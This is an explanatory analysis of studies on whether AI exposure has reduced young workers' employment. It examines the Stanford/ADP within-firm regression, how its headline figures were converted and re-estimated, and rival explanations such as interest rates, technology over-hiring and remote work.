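Employment across all ages in the ADP analysis sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It also grew in the most exposed quintile, but more slowly, by about 4%.

Overall employment can grow healthily while people starting their careers face a serious problem, because young workers are too small a group to change the total much. They made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If 57% of them were in the two most exposed quintiles, as in the paper's sample, those exposed young workers were about 4% of all workers. An 11% fall in their employment would lower total employment by less than half a percent.

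More recent figures are weaker than the average since 2022. ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reported that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.2% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed occupations was 0.6% higher. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP found growth of 0.1% in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed. Employment in exposed occupations has roughly stopped growing, but these figures don't show the mass displacement that some forecasts describe.

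National unemployment figures don't show such displacement either. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, uses the government's household survey to compare unemployment rates by AI exposure. Since 2022, the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

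Unemployment rates are a poor test of the hiring result because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked has no occupation and so does not appear in any exposure group. The comparison can show that experienced office workers are not losing their jobs in unusual numbers, but it leaves out some of the people most likely to be hurt when firms stop hiring beginners.

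### Base pay barely changed

The authors use the payroll records to compare growth in workers' annual base pay, adjusted for inflation. In both the 2025 and 2026 papers, they find little difference by age or exposure quintile, although pay might be expected to fall if employers want fewer young workers in exposed jobs.

An average can mislead if the mix of workers changes. Suppose a firm has one new recruit on $50,000 and one employee with three years' experience on $70,000, so average pay is $60,000. If the recruit leaves and the firm does not hire a replacement, the average rises to $70,000, although nobody has had a raise.

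Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at pay for people who stayed at the same firm and for new recruits. Among those who stayed, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs for both young and older workers. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure, while starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. All these differences are small compared with the employment gap of about 20 percentage points.

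One explanation is that wages are slow to adjust, because employers dislike cutting salaries and find it easier to leave a post empty. Another is that AI has opposing effects on pay. If it takes over the simpler parts of a job, the remaining work may require more skill and pay better, but if it takes over the skilled parts, pay may fall. The data cannot separate these explanations.

Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and company stock. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the share of pay from these sources is largest in the highly exposed, high-income occupations where an adjustment would matter most. For example, a software company could halve a new developer's stock award without any change in the base-pay data.

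## The within-firm regression behind the 13%

Raw headcounts add up workers from every firm in the sample, so they mix changes inside firms with changes between them. If software companies have a few bad years while warehouse operators do well, young people's employment will fall in exposed jobs and rise in less exposed ones, even if no company changes the mix of people it employs. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues got the 13% figure in August 2025 from a regression that compares exposed and less exposed young workers at the same firm in the same month.

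### The equation

The regression uses counts of workers aged 22 to 25. Each firm has one count for every exposure quintile in every month, which makes 275 counts over the 55 months of the first version. The equation splits the expected size of each count into three parts:

log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + δ(f,t) + γ(q,t)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y(f,q,t) | Number of young workers at firm f, in exposure quintile q, in month t |
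| E[ ] | The expected, or average, value of that number |
| α(f,q) | Firm-quintile effect: the firm's usual number of young workers in that quintile |
| δ(f,t) | Firm-time effect: whatever changes all of the firm's young employment by the same percentage in that month |
| γ(q,t) | The change in the quintile's employment since the base month, relative to quintile 1 |

The paper writes γ inside a double sum, Σ Σ γ(q′,j) × 1{t = j} × 1{q′ = q}, over quintiles 2 to 5 and every month except October 2022. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so at most one γ applies to any count. The paper calls the firm-time effect β, but this section uses δ to avoid confusion with the exposure score. The published equation also ends with an error term, which is unnecessary because the left side is already an expected value.

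The equation sets γ to zero for quintile 1 and for October 2022. Every other γ therefore measures how a more exposed quintile's change in employment between October 2022 and another month differs from quintile 1's. Economists call this an event study because it gives a separate estimate for each month before and after an event, here the release of ChatGPT.

With four quintiles and 54 months, each age group has 216 of these estimates. The 13% comes from one of them, the estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 in quintile 5 in the final month of the data.

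### Why the authors used a Poisson regression

Many of the counts are zero. A firm with a dozen young workers may well have none in quintile 2 in a given month. Because zero has no logarithm, an ordinary regression on log employment would have to leave that month out, losing some of the most informative cases, such as a firm that had two young accountants in 2022 and has none now.

A common fix is to add one to every count before taking the logarithm, but this distorts small numbers. A firm that goes from no young accountants to one would show a rise of 69 log points, while a firm that goes from 100 to 150 would show a rise of only 40.

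Poisson regression avoids the problem because it models the logarithm of the average count instead of the average of the logarithms. An average can be positive even if some of the counts are zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Chen and Roth's 2024 paper, *Logs with Zeros?*, as their reason for choosing the method. Despite the name, the counts do not have to follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the equation for the average is right.

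### What the firm-time effect removes

In this invented example, a software company and a warehouse operator employ young people in both quintile 5 and quintile 1. The software company has a bad few years and the warehouse operator has good ones. The last two columns show two ways this could turn out:

| | October 2022 | July 2025, case A | July 2025, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, quintile 5 | 200 | 160 | 144 |
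| Software company, quintile 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Warehouse operator, quintile 5 | 50 | 60 | 54 |
| Warehouse operator, quintile 1 | 200 | 240 | 240 |
| **Both firms, quintile 5** | **250** | **220** | **198** |
| **Both firms, quintile 1** | **250** | **280** | **280** |
| Relative change, pooled headcounts | n/a | −21% | −29% |
| Relative change within firms | n/a | 0% | −10% |

In case A, the software company cuts both groups by 20% and the warehouse operator expands both by 20%. Neither firm changes its mix, but the pooled headcounts show a 21% relative decline in exposed jobs, only because most of the exposed workers were at the shrinking firm. The firm-time effect absorbs each firm's overall change, so γ is zero.

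In case B, exposed jobs also fall 10% behind inside each firm. The regression finds this 10% and ignores the rest of the 29%. For the software company's 144 exposed workers, the three parts of the equation add up as follows:

log 200 + log 0.8 + log 0.9 = 5.30 − 0.22 − 0.11 = 4.97, which is log 144

The first number is α, the second is δ and the third is γ, a decline of about 11 log points.

The firm-time effect controls for any event, such as a merger or a lost contract, that affects all of a firm's young workers equally. It also controls for some data errors. For example, if a firm stops recording job titles for a random half of its staff, every quintile's count halves and γ does not change.

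The firm-time effect can also absorb job losses caused by AI. Suppose a call-centre company loses contracts because its clients have started using chatbots, and it cuts staff in every quintile by the same share. The within-firm estimate leaves out those losses. It covers only one way that AI could reduce young people's employment, by changing the mix of jobs inside a firm.

### Shocks that hit an occupation everywhere

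Exposed jobs in Case B could have fallen behind because both firms bought AI tools, or because both hired too many programmers in 2021 and later cut back. The counts, and therefore the estimate, would be the same either way. The firm-time effect removes only what a firm's quintiles have in common, so γ includes the effect of any shock to exposed occupations across many firms.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues originally used over-hiring as their example, but their 2026 paper extends the point to any characteristic of an occupation that is unrelated to AI but changes hiring within a firm. Testing such explanations requires comparing occupations that differ in that characteristic, which a control for the firm cannot do.

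A large employer may also have its offices in one state and its warehouses in another. A local downturn that hits only the offices would look like a decline in exposed jobs, because both sites count as the same firm.

A shock that affects every quintile equally can still create a gap in employment between them. In the example from the section on entry-level workers, an equal cut in recruitment shrank the exposed group to 90 workers but the less exposed group only to 95, because existing staff who turned 22 kept joining the less exposed group. Even at a single firm, the regression would show a relative decline of about 5 log points. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the firm-time effect does not fully absorb a firm-wide hiring freeze.

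### A separate regression for each age group

The authors run the regression separately for each of the six age bands, so each firm has a different firm-time effect for its 22- to 25-year-olds than for its 45-year-olds. If a firm reduces its number of young workers equally in all exposure quintiles, the firm-time effect in the youngest group's regression absorbs the change. A single regression with one firm-time effect for all ages would not do this.

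The regressions do not directly test whether young workers fared worse than their older colleagues. The estimates for most older groups are not statistically significant, but this does not prove a difference, because an imprecise estimate can be insignificant even if the true decline is as large as it is for young workers. The smaller size of the older groups' estimates is better evidence of a difference.

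The set of firms also differs between regressions, because each firm must have enough workers in the age group concerned. A company with many 45-year-olds and few recent graduates may appear in the regression for older workers but not in the one for young workers.

### How the authors calculate the margin of error

A firm's payroll counts usually change little from month to month. A firm with 20 young accountants in June probably employs most of the same people in July, so the July count adds little new information. Treating all 275 counts for a firm as independent would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

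They therefore cluster the standard errors by firm, which allows the counts from one firm to be correlated in any way. The precision then depends roughly on the number of firms rather than the number of monthly counts.

Clustering by firm still assumes that firms are independent of one another. This is doubtful if an occupation has a bad year everywhere, because thousands of firms may then cut the same kind of job at once. The published margins of error mainly reflect uncertainty about which firms were in the sample. They account much less for the possibility that a few large occupations, such as customer service, produced the result by chance. The occupation-by-occupation regression in the previous section is better suited to assessing that possibility.

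### Which firms the estimate depends on

For the August 2025 estimate, Brynjolfsson and colleagues included only firms that met two conditions. A firm needed at least ten workers aged 22 to 25 in every month. Its monthly counts of these workers also had to total at least 100 in each exposure quintile over the 55 months, an average of just under two per month. The 2026 paper sometimes describes the second condition as 100 "workers", but the formula adds monthly counts, so someone employed for a year counts 12 times.

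The first filter excludes most small businesses. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample, so a firm with a typical age mix would need about 135 full-time employees to have ten in that age group.

The second filter excludes specialised firms, which may matter more. A software consultancy with 40 young developers and no young cleaners, labourers or machine operators has nobody in quintile 1, so the authors leave it out. It could not contribute to the comparison anyway, because it has no other group to compare the developers with. If their number fell from 40 to 10, the firm-time effect could absorb the whole fall.

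Among the remaining firms, those with many young workers on both sides of the comparison have the most influence. A company with 1,000 young developers and two young cleaners has little influence because losing one cleaner would halve its comparison group. The estimate therefore depends most on large, mixed employers, which might include manufacturers with head offices or hotel groups with booking centres. It provides little information about young people at law firms, advertising agencies or small software companies.

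Another problem with the first filter is that a firm must have at least ten young workers in every month, including the last. If a company had 15 in 2022 and cut to eight by 2025, the filter excludes it from the entire period. This removes some of the firms where young people's employment fell most. If those cuts were mainly in exposed jobs, the regression would understate the decline.

### How 12 log points became 13%

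The text of the August 2025 paper gives the decline in quintile 5 as 12 log points. The 2026 appendix gives a more precise figure of 11.7, with a p-value of 0.02. This means that if the true effect were zero, there would be a 2% chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero.

A change of 12 log points is a fall of 11.3% or a rise of 12.7%, and only the rise rounds to the published 13%. The 16% in the November version also matches a rise. Both figures therefore appear to be declines converted as if they were rises, though this is an inference from the arithmetic because neither version explains the conversion. Converted as declines, the two estimates would be about 11% and 14%.

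The p-value of 0.02 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 22 log points, so the first version's data were compatible with a very large decline or almost none. Press reports of "13%" did not convey this uncertainty.

### Two more months of data and a 16% decline

In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept the same equation, filters and base month but moved the end of the data from July to September 2025. The estimate rose from 12 to 15 log points.

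The raw headcounts in the same paper do not suggest that the decline was speeding up, though the change in the regression result could easily be read that way. In both versions, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles had fallen by 6% since late 2022. The headcounts cover two quintiles and the regression result covers one, so they need not change together, but an increase of a quarter in two months is suspicious when the raw figure has barely changed.

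The spike in missing job titles in September 2025 is one possible cause. The firm-time effect corrects for this only if titles disappear at the same rate in every quintile. Suppose a firm has 40 young office workers in quintile 5 and 40 young warehouse workers in quintile 1, and the titles of half the office workers go missing from the data. The regression would show a decline of 69 log points at that firm, even though everyone still works there.

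The set of firms also changed, because each firm now needed records for two more months. All of these changes are small compared with the estimate's margin of error, so the difference between 13% and 16% is weak evidence of any real change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless kept 16% as their headline figure for months and still used it in conference slides in January 2026.

### The 2026 re-estimates

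For the August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the regression again on data to June 2026, with November 2022 as the base month. They used the original filters and three looser versions. The loosest, which they call minimal, requires only one young worker at the firm in each month and at least one in each quintile at some point. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 in log points, relative to quintile 1:

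| Data and filters | Quintile 4 | Quintile 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First version, original filters | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −11.7 (p = 0.02) |
| 2026 version, original filters | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) |
| 2026 version, quintile total of at least 50 | −12 (significant) | −6 (not significant) |
| 2026 version, quintile total of at least 10 | −11 (less precise) | −7 (less precise) |
| 2026 version, minimal filters | −11.3 (p = 0.003) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |

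Under the original filters, the estimate behind the 13% has more than halved and is no longer statistically significant. Correctly converted to a percentage, it is now a decline of about 5%. The estimate for quintile 4 has instead grown slightly.

The size of the estimates varies little with the choice of filter, from −5 to −7 for quintile 5 and from −11 to −13 for quintile 4. The original claim that the results were "not sensitive to these restrictions" still seems fair about their size. The filters mainly affect precision. The minimal filters include more firms, which narrows the margin of error enough to make the quintile 5 estimate significant.

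The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the −5.3 that runs from a fall of about 14 or 15 log points to a rise of about 4. That range includes the original −11.7, so the insignificant result does not show that the decline was zero. But the two estimates come from overlapping payroll records, so chance should produce a smaller difference between them than between estimates from unrelated samples. Something in the data or their processing probably changed the result.

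The new results also weaken one of the paper's original arguments. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that the within-firm decline was about as large as the decline in the raw data, and concluded that the trends did not come from shocks to firms that employ unusually many exposed young workers. By June 2026, the raw gap between quintiles 5 and 1 was about 21 log points, three to four times the within-firm estimate.

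Most of the raw gap for quintile 5 therefore disappears in the within-firm comparison. This may be because exposed young workers are concentrated at firms that have cut back generally, as in case A of the example, or because the firms in the regression differ from the rest, since specialised employers contribute so little to it. Neither explanation rules out AI, which could have hurt the firms that cut back.

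Quintile 4's employment growth, by contrast, was about 16 percentage points lower than quintile 1's in the occupation-by-occupation regression for firms present since 2021, and most of that gap remains within firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as broadly similar after accounting for firm-level shocks. That description is reasonable for quintile 4 but generous for quintile 5, which produced the original headline.

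The second most exposed group now shows a larger within-firm decline than the most exposed group, which also fits poorly with a simple account based on AI exposure. However, the margins of error are wide enough that the true order could be the reverse. For older workers, the estimates are small, and the few significant ones are either much smaller than those for the youngest group or have the opposite sign.

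### What changed between the two estimates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of the within-firm results to better matching of occupation codes to exposure scores and a new method for filling in missing codes. But the final month of data also moved from July 2025 to June 2026, the base month moved by one month, and the set of firms changed. They do not report the effect of each change separately.

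The extra months are unlikely to explain the smaller decline. Exposed young workers fell further behind in the raw headcounts over that period. The within-firm gap could have shrunk while the overall gap widened, but there is no obvious reason why it would.

A longer period can also change which firms pass the same filters. A firm now needs ten young workers in each of 66 months instead of 55, which is stricter. But the minimum total of 100 per quintile is slightly easier to reach, because it now averages 1.5 young workers a month instead of 1.8.

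Changes to the code matching could have a large effect because many of the counts are so small. Suppose a firm has ten young workers in quintile 5 and ten in quintile 4. Four of those in quintile 5 belong to an occupation that shrinks from four workers to one, and nothing else changes. If a corrected match moves that occupation to quintile 4, the results change like this:

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
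|---|---|---|
| Quintile 5 | 10 to 7 workers (−36 log points) | 6 to 6 workers (0) |
| Quintile 4 | 10 to 10 workers (0) | 14 to 11 workers (−24 log points) |

The actual results changed in this direction, with a smaller decline in quintile 5 and a slightly larger one in quintile 4. A correction to quintile 1 is a less likely cause, because both estimates are measured against quintile 1 and would have moved in the same direction. A shift of occupations between the top two quintiles is therefore a plausible explanation, though the published results are not enough to confirm it.

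The effect of filling in missing codes is harder to assess. In the raw headcounts, it increases the decline in quintile 5 from 8% to 12%, so it would be surprising if it made the within-firm decline smaller. That could still happen if firms had stopped recording titles mainly for young office staff, because the first version would have counted some of those workers as lost jobs, while the new method would count them as employed.

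The authors could resolve much of this by publishing the new regression's estimate for July 2025 alongside the old one. They plot estimates for every month, but the text gives figures only for June 2026. If the new method gives about −5 for July 2025 as well, the original 13% was largely a product of the old data processing. If it gives about −12, the within-firm gap has narrowed since then.

### Why the headline changed

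In the 2025 versions, the within-firm decline was one of the paper's six main facts and supplied the number in the abstract. In the 2026 paper, it has moved to a section on alternative explanations, with the details in an appendix.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they switched to the kept-pace shortfall for its simplicity. They do not give the weakening of the old estimate as a reason, though they disclose it in two footnotes and the appendix. In their public summary, they also write that the firm-adjusted estimates have become "more sensitive to specification choices", and that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused.

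Simplicity is a good reason for the switch, and a headline should not depend on which of two reasonable code-matching tables the authors use. But with the original measure and filters, the August 2026 headline would have been a decline of about 5% that was not statistically significant. The new measure gives a 19% decline, partly because it includes the differences between firms that the authors had designed the regression to remove.

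## Testing interest rates, technology hiring and remote work

The within-firm regression cannot remove the effect of a shock that hit the same kinds of job at many firms at once. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, lists rising interest rates, pandemic over-hiring and remote work as possible causes besides AI. Each could have hurt office jobs, which rank highest for AI exposure, more than manual ones.

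Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations mainly with the occupation-by-occupation regression. Without controls, the gap between quintiles 5 and 1 for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 18 percentage points (−0.179) at firms present since 2018 and 19 points (−0.193) at firms present since 2021. If one of the rival factors accounts for the gap, the gap should shrink when the regression compares occupations that the factor affected equally.

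### The case for interest rates

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, as Axios reported in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make borrowing and investment more expensive, so firms hire less. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the rate increases explain young office workers' troubles better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, published their article, which responds to the August 2025 version of the Stanford paper.

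Their strongest evidence is the timing of a fall in job adverts. They analysed more than 238 million US adverts from the data company Lightcast and ranked occupations by the same β scores as the Stanford study. Adverts for occupations in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so it cannot have started the fall.

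Iscenko and Curto Millet also think the first part of the employment decline came too quickly for AI to be the cause. By June 2023, nearly half of the fall among young software and customer service workers had already happened. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's technology to other companies' software only that March, and it did not launch a business version of the chatbot until August. In a Census Bureau survey from the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI within six months to produce goods or services. That wording leaves out uses such as marketing and recruitment, and Lambert and Schindler note that the Bureau later widened the question to cover all business functions. Even so, few employers had probably reorganised their work around chatbots by mid-2023.

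Iscenko and Curto Millet see the later fall in employment as a delayed result of that drop in hiring, which would shrink the youngest group first. They imagine a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire nobody for a year and lay nobody off, the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter, while the older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

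Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply to the interest-rate explanation that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. This is not strong evidence against a shock in 2022, because a single cut in hiring can shrink a group of young workers for several years. Suppose a profession has 100 workers aged 22 to 25 and recruits only at 22. If it cuts its yearly intake from 25 people to 20 and leaves it there, the group falls to 95, 90, 85 and then 80 over four years. Real workforces adjust faster, since people also join at 23 or 24 and many change jobs each year.

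The weaker part of the case is why higher rates should have hurt AI-exposed jobs in particular. Iscenko and Curto Millet give two reasons:

- About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. They describe these industries as the most sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty.
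- Adverts for exposed occupations also fell more in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible. In the ADP records, however, hiring rates fell less in exposed jobs than in other jobs during the pandemic.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that adverts for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. If AI were replacing beginners, junior adverts should have fallen further than senior ones. But Lambert and Schindler, who also use Lightcast adverts, found that the share open to people with little experience fell more in exposed occupations. To identify junior roles, Iscenko and Curto Millet use labels that Lightcast infers from job titles and descriptions, while Lambert and Schindler use the years of experience an employer asks for, which more than half of US adverts do not state.

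Evidence from Sweden gives some support to the sceptics. Its central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers writing in ProMarket used that gap to separate the effects of interest rates and ChatGPT on job adverts from the public employment service, and found little evidence of a ChatGPT effect. But adverts do not record the age of the person who gets the job, so this is not a direct test of the Stanford result.

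### The Stanford reply on rates and timing

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Across occupations, the correlation between AI exposure and interest rate sensitivity is about −0.33.

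They also split occupations into those with above-median and below-median sensitivity to interest rates. In both halves, young workers' employment fell more in the most AI-exposed occupations than in the average occupation. The split is imperfect because few occupations are low in both AI exposure and rate sensitivity, or high in both. The 2026 paper therefore merges the two least exposed quintiles in one half and the two most exposed in the other.

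They conceded that the within-firm decline became significant only in 2024, which fits the arrival of business AI tools much better than a start in late 2022 would. But these estimates come from older data processing that the authors have since replaced.

The authors do not attribute the early part of the divergence to AI alone. This concession is a bigger problem for the current 19% headline figure than for the original 13%, because the 19% is based on raw headcounts, which include that early part.

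### How the interest-rate control works

The control comes from Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020), in *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market*. They estimated how unemployment in 32 groups of occupations responds when the Federal Reserve changes rates unexpectedly:

1. They built a history of unemployment for each group from the Current Population Survey.
2. They isolated the part of each rate change that the central bank's usual response to prices and employment would not predict. This matters because the bank often raises rates when the economy is strong, so a simple comparison could make higher rates look good for jobs.
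3. They estimated how each group's unemployment changed over the following quarters.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add up each group's response over two years, then sort occupations into quintiles by rate sensitivity. They include these in the regression alongside the AI exposure quintiles. The gap for the youngest workers hardly changes, going from −0.179 to −0.178. In the panel of firms present since 2021, it narrows from −0.193 to −0.174.

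Taken at face value, this rules out interest rates as the main explanation. But it is a little odd that the control makes so little difference. Roughly, adding a control changes the estimated gap by this amount:

change in gap ≈ (effect of rate sensitivity on job growth) × (difference in rate sensitivity between quintiles 5 and 1)

The second term should not be zero, because AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to rates. If higher rates had reduced employment in the jobs that the measure classifies as sensitive, controlling for them should have made the AI gap larger. The gap stayed the same in one panel and shrank slightly in the other, so the measure does not seem to identify the jobs that young people lost or failed to get after 2022. Either higher rates had little effect on which occupations declined, or the measure does not capture how this round of rate rises affected them.

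Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the measure comes from rate shocks before 2020, which worked mostly through goods industries. It may therefore miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies, banks and consultancies, which are central to Iscenko and Curto Millet's case.

The measure is also coarse, with 32 groups covering just over 600 occupations, so about 19 occupations share each score on average. The scores do not vary by age, although young workers may be more sensitive to rates than older ones. Unemployment by occupation leaves out graduates who have never worked, so it would barely reflect a hiring freeze that mainly hurt them.

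Both sides cite Zens and colleagues, who found that workers with easily automated tasks suffer more when interest rates rise. Iscenko and Curto Millet take this as support for their view. But the finding concerns an older kind of automation, which affects repetitive, standardised work. Much of that work is in factories and has low β scores, so the finding does not show that jobs exposed to language models are sensitive to rates.

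The rate control is therefore useful evidence against a general interest-rate effect, but weak evidence about the disputed office industries. The within-firm regression addresses those industries more directly, and most of the quintile 5 gap disappeared in that regression with the 2026 data.

### Technology hiring and the software tax change

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023. Software developers are in the most exposed quintile, so a hiring slump in one industry could look like an effect of AI.

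US tax law changed at the same time. Until 2022, firms could deduct the full cost of research and development, including software development, from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. An amendment to section 174 of the tax code ended this. Suppose a young company earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers' salaries. Under the old rule, it has no taxable profit. If it can deduct only $200,000 of the salaries in the first year, it owes tax on $800,000 even though it has no money left, which makes hiring another developer much harder.

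Brynjolfsson and colleagues check both explanations by removing the jobs and firms most likely to be affected. They first leave out all computer occupations, and then separately leave out firms in the information sector and in computer systems design. The table gives employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds relative to quintile 1, with standard errors in brackets:

| Sample | Quintile 4 | Quintile 5 |
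|---|---|---|
| All occupations and firms | −0.164 (0.038) | −0.193 (0.033) |
| Without computer occupations | −0.164 (0.038) | −0.190 (0.034) |
| Without technology firms | −0.147 (0.039) | −0.166 (0.033) |

Excluding computer occupations makes almost no difference to the results. It removes only eight of the 624 occupations, apparently all from quintile 5, since the estimates for the other quintiles do not change. Quintile 5 still contains many other office jobs. The overall result therefore does not depend on the fall in young developers' employment, which drew much of the attention when the study came out.

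Excluding technology firms has a somewhat larger effect, shrinking the gap by about a seventh. This suggests that the industry's troubles contributed to the result but did not cause most of it.

These results are strong evidence against the tax change as a general explanation, because it should have hurt developers more than receptionists. The tax change also covered other research spending, so it could have affected engineers in quintile 5 too, but it has little to do with customer service or bookkeeping.

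Over-hiring is harder to rule out, since it may not have been confined to technology. A bank or retailer that took on too many recruiters, marketing staff and call-centre workers in 2021 would remain in both restricted samples. Removing an industry tests whether that industry drives the result, but not whether over-hiring elsewhere does. It would be better to control for how far each occupation had grown beyond its usual level by 2022.

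### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler challenge the AI explanation most directly. They argue that remote work makes beginners less attractive to employers because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly away from experienced colleagues. One study they cite found that software engineers got 18.3% more feedback when they sat near their co-workers, and that code quality improved most among younger and newer staff.

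They set out the argument in a simple model. A junior worker is worth something to the firm now and may become a valuable senior worker later:

V_J = (current contribution + λ × V_S) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

V_J and V_S are the values of a junior and a senior worker to the firm, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, δ is the rate at which juniors leave, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future gains. The current contribution is what the junior produces, minus pay and the senior time spent on supervision. Remote work lowers V_J by increasing the senior time needed for supervision and reducing λ.

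If juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit, the junior share of hiring is 1 ÷ (1 + V_S/V_J). Suppose a senior's value to the firm (V_S) is $100,000 and a junior's (V_J) is $50,000. A third of new hires will then be junior. If remote work lowers the junior's value to $40,000, the share falls to 29% without any automation.

To test this, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job adverts in their four countries. They scored each occupation for remote work by the share of its adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one remote day a week or some other hybrid arrangement. This score correlates closely with AI exposure (rank correlation 0.77). Accountants and software developers score high on both, while electricians and janitors score low on both.

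They then compared 2017–2019 with 2023–2025, first with each exposure score alone and then with both in the same regression. The estimates show the change in percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure:

| Outcome and unit of comparison | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI | AI alone | AI, with remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state and occupation | −1.69* | −1.42* | −1.34* | −0.41 |
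| Junior share of hires, by firm and broad occupation | −1.88* | −1.57* | −1.59* | −0.45 |
| Adverts asking for three years' experience or less, by state and occupation | −1.04* | −1.12* | −0.63* | +0.11 |
| Adverts asking for three years' experience or less, by firm and broad occupation | −1.29* | −1.17* | −1.03* | −0.15 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Each score alone predicts a decline in junior hiring. When both are included in the same model, the remote-work estimate barely changes, while the AI estimate loses most of its size and is no longer statistically significant. Results from studies that measure only AI exposure may therefore reflect the effect of remote work.

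The pattern is strong, but it is less conclusive for hires than it looks. In the first row, the AI estimate of −0.41 has a standard error of 0.36, so a decline of a full point remains plausible. The difference of about one point between the two joint estimates is probably not statistically significant, because estimates for overlapping measures tend to err in opposite directions. The evidence from adverts separates the two measures more clearly.

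Lambert and Schindler tried to rule out the possibility that remote work had the larger estimate only because the AI score is noisier. They simulated data in which only AI mattered, then added random error to the AI score. Even when the score contained as much error as real information, the analysis wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in fewer than 5% of trials. They also tried other measures of AI exposure and remote work, and remote work had the larger estimate in 21 of 24 comparisons.

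Lambert and Schindler also have some evidence on actual remote work. Among firms with similar exposure to AI and remote work, those that advertised any remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later saw the junior share of their hires fall by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than those that did not. This is better evidence than an occupation score, but firms choose whether to offer remote work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted it were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable measure of AI adoption, so they could not check whether the same firms were using more AI.

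Timing is also a problem for the remote work explanation, because remote work spread in 2020 but, by Lambert and Schindler's account, the junior share of hiring began its sustained fall only in late 2022. They suggest that employers adjusted their hiring once emergency arrangements had become permanent, which is plausible but requires a delay of about two years. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, reads the same chart as showing a decline from early 2022. That would shorten the delay for remote work and make an explanation based on AI alone harder to defend.

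### Remote work in the Stanford data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added two measures of remote work to their employment regression. One is the score that Lambert and Schindler used, which the pair shared with them. The other, from Dingel and Neiman, classifies each occupation as possible or impossible to do from home. The table gives the gap between quintiles 5 and 1 for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points:

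| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Lambert and Schindler's remote-work score | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |

Remote work accounts for at most about 15% of the gap. Among jobs that people can't do from home, young workers' employment still grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, which include bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Poor supervision over video calls is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in the number of young bank tellers.

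These regressions measure headcount, however, while Lambert and Schindler measured the make-up of new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also ran the other team's state-by-occupation regression on ADP data, defining junior workers by age. The results are in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, relative to 2019:

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
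| AI alone | −0.43* | −0.48* | −0.76* | −0.81* | −1.06* |
| Remote work alone | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| AI, with remote work | −0.59* | −0.64* | −0.98* | −0.85* | −1.52* |
| Remote work, with AI | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.05 | +0.59 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

In this test, the AI estimate holds up and grows when remote work is included. Between 2019 and 2025, young workers' share of hires fell 1.52 percentage points more in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI than in another with the same amount of remote work. For example, the share might stay at 20% in the less exposed occupation and fall to about 18.5% in the more exposed one. Remote work has no clear link with the young share in either version.

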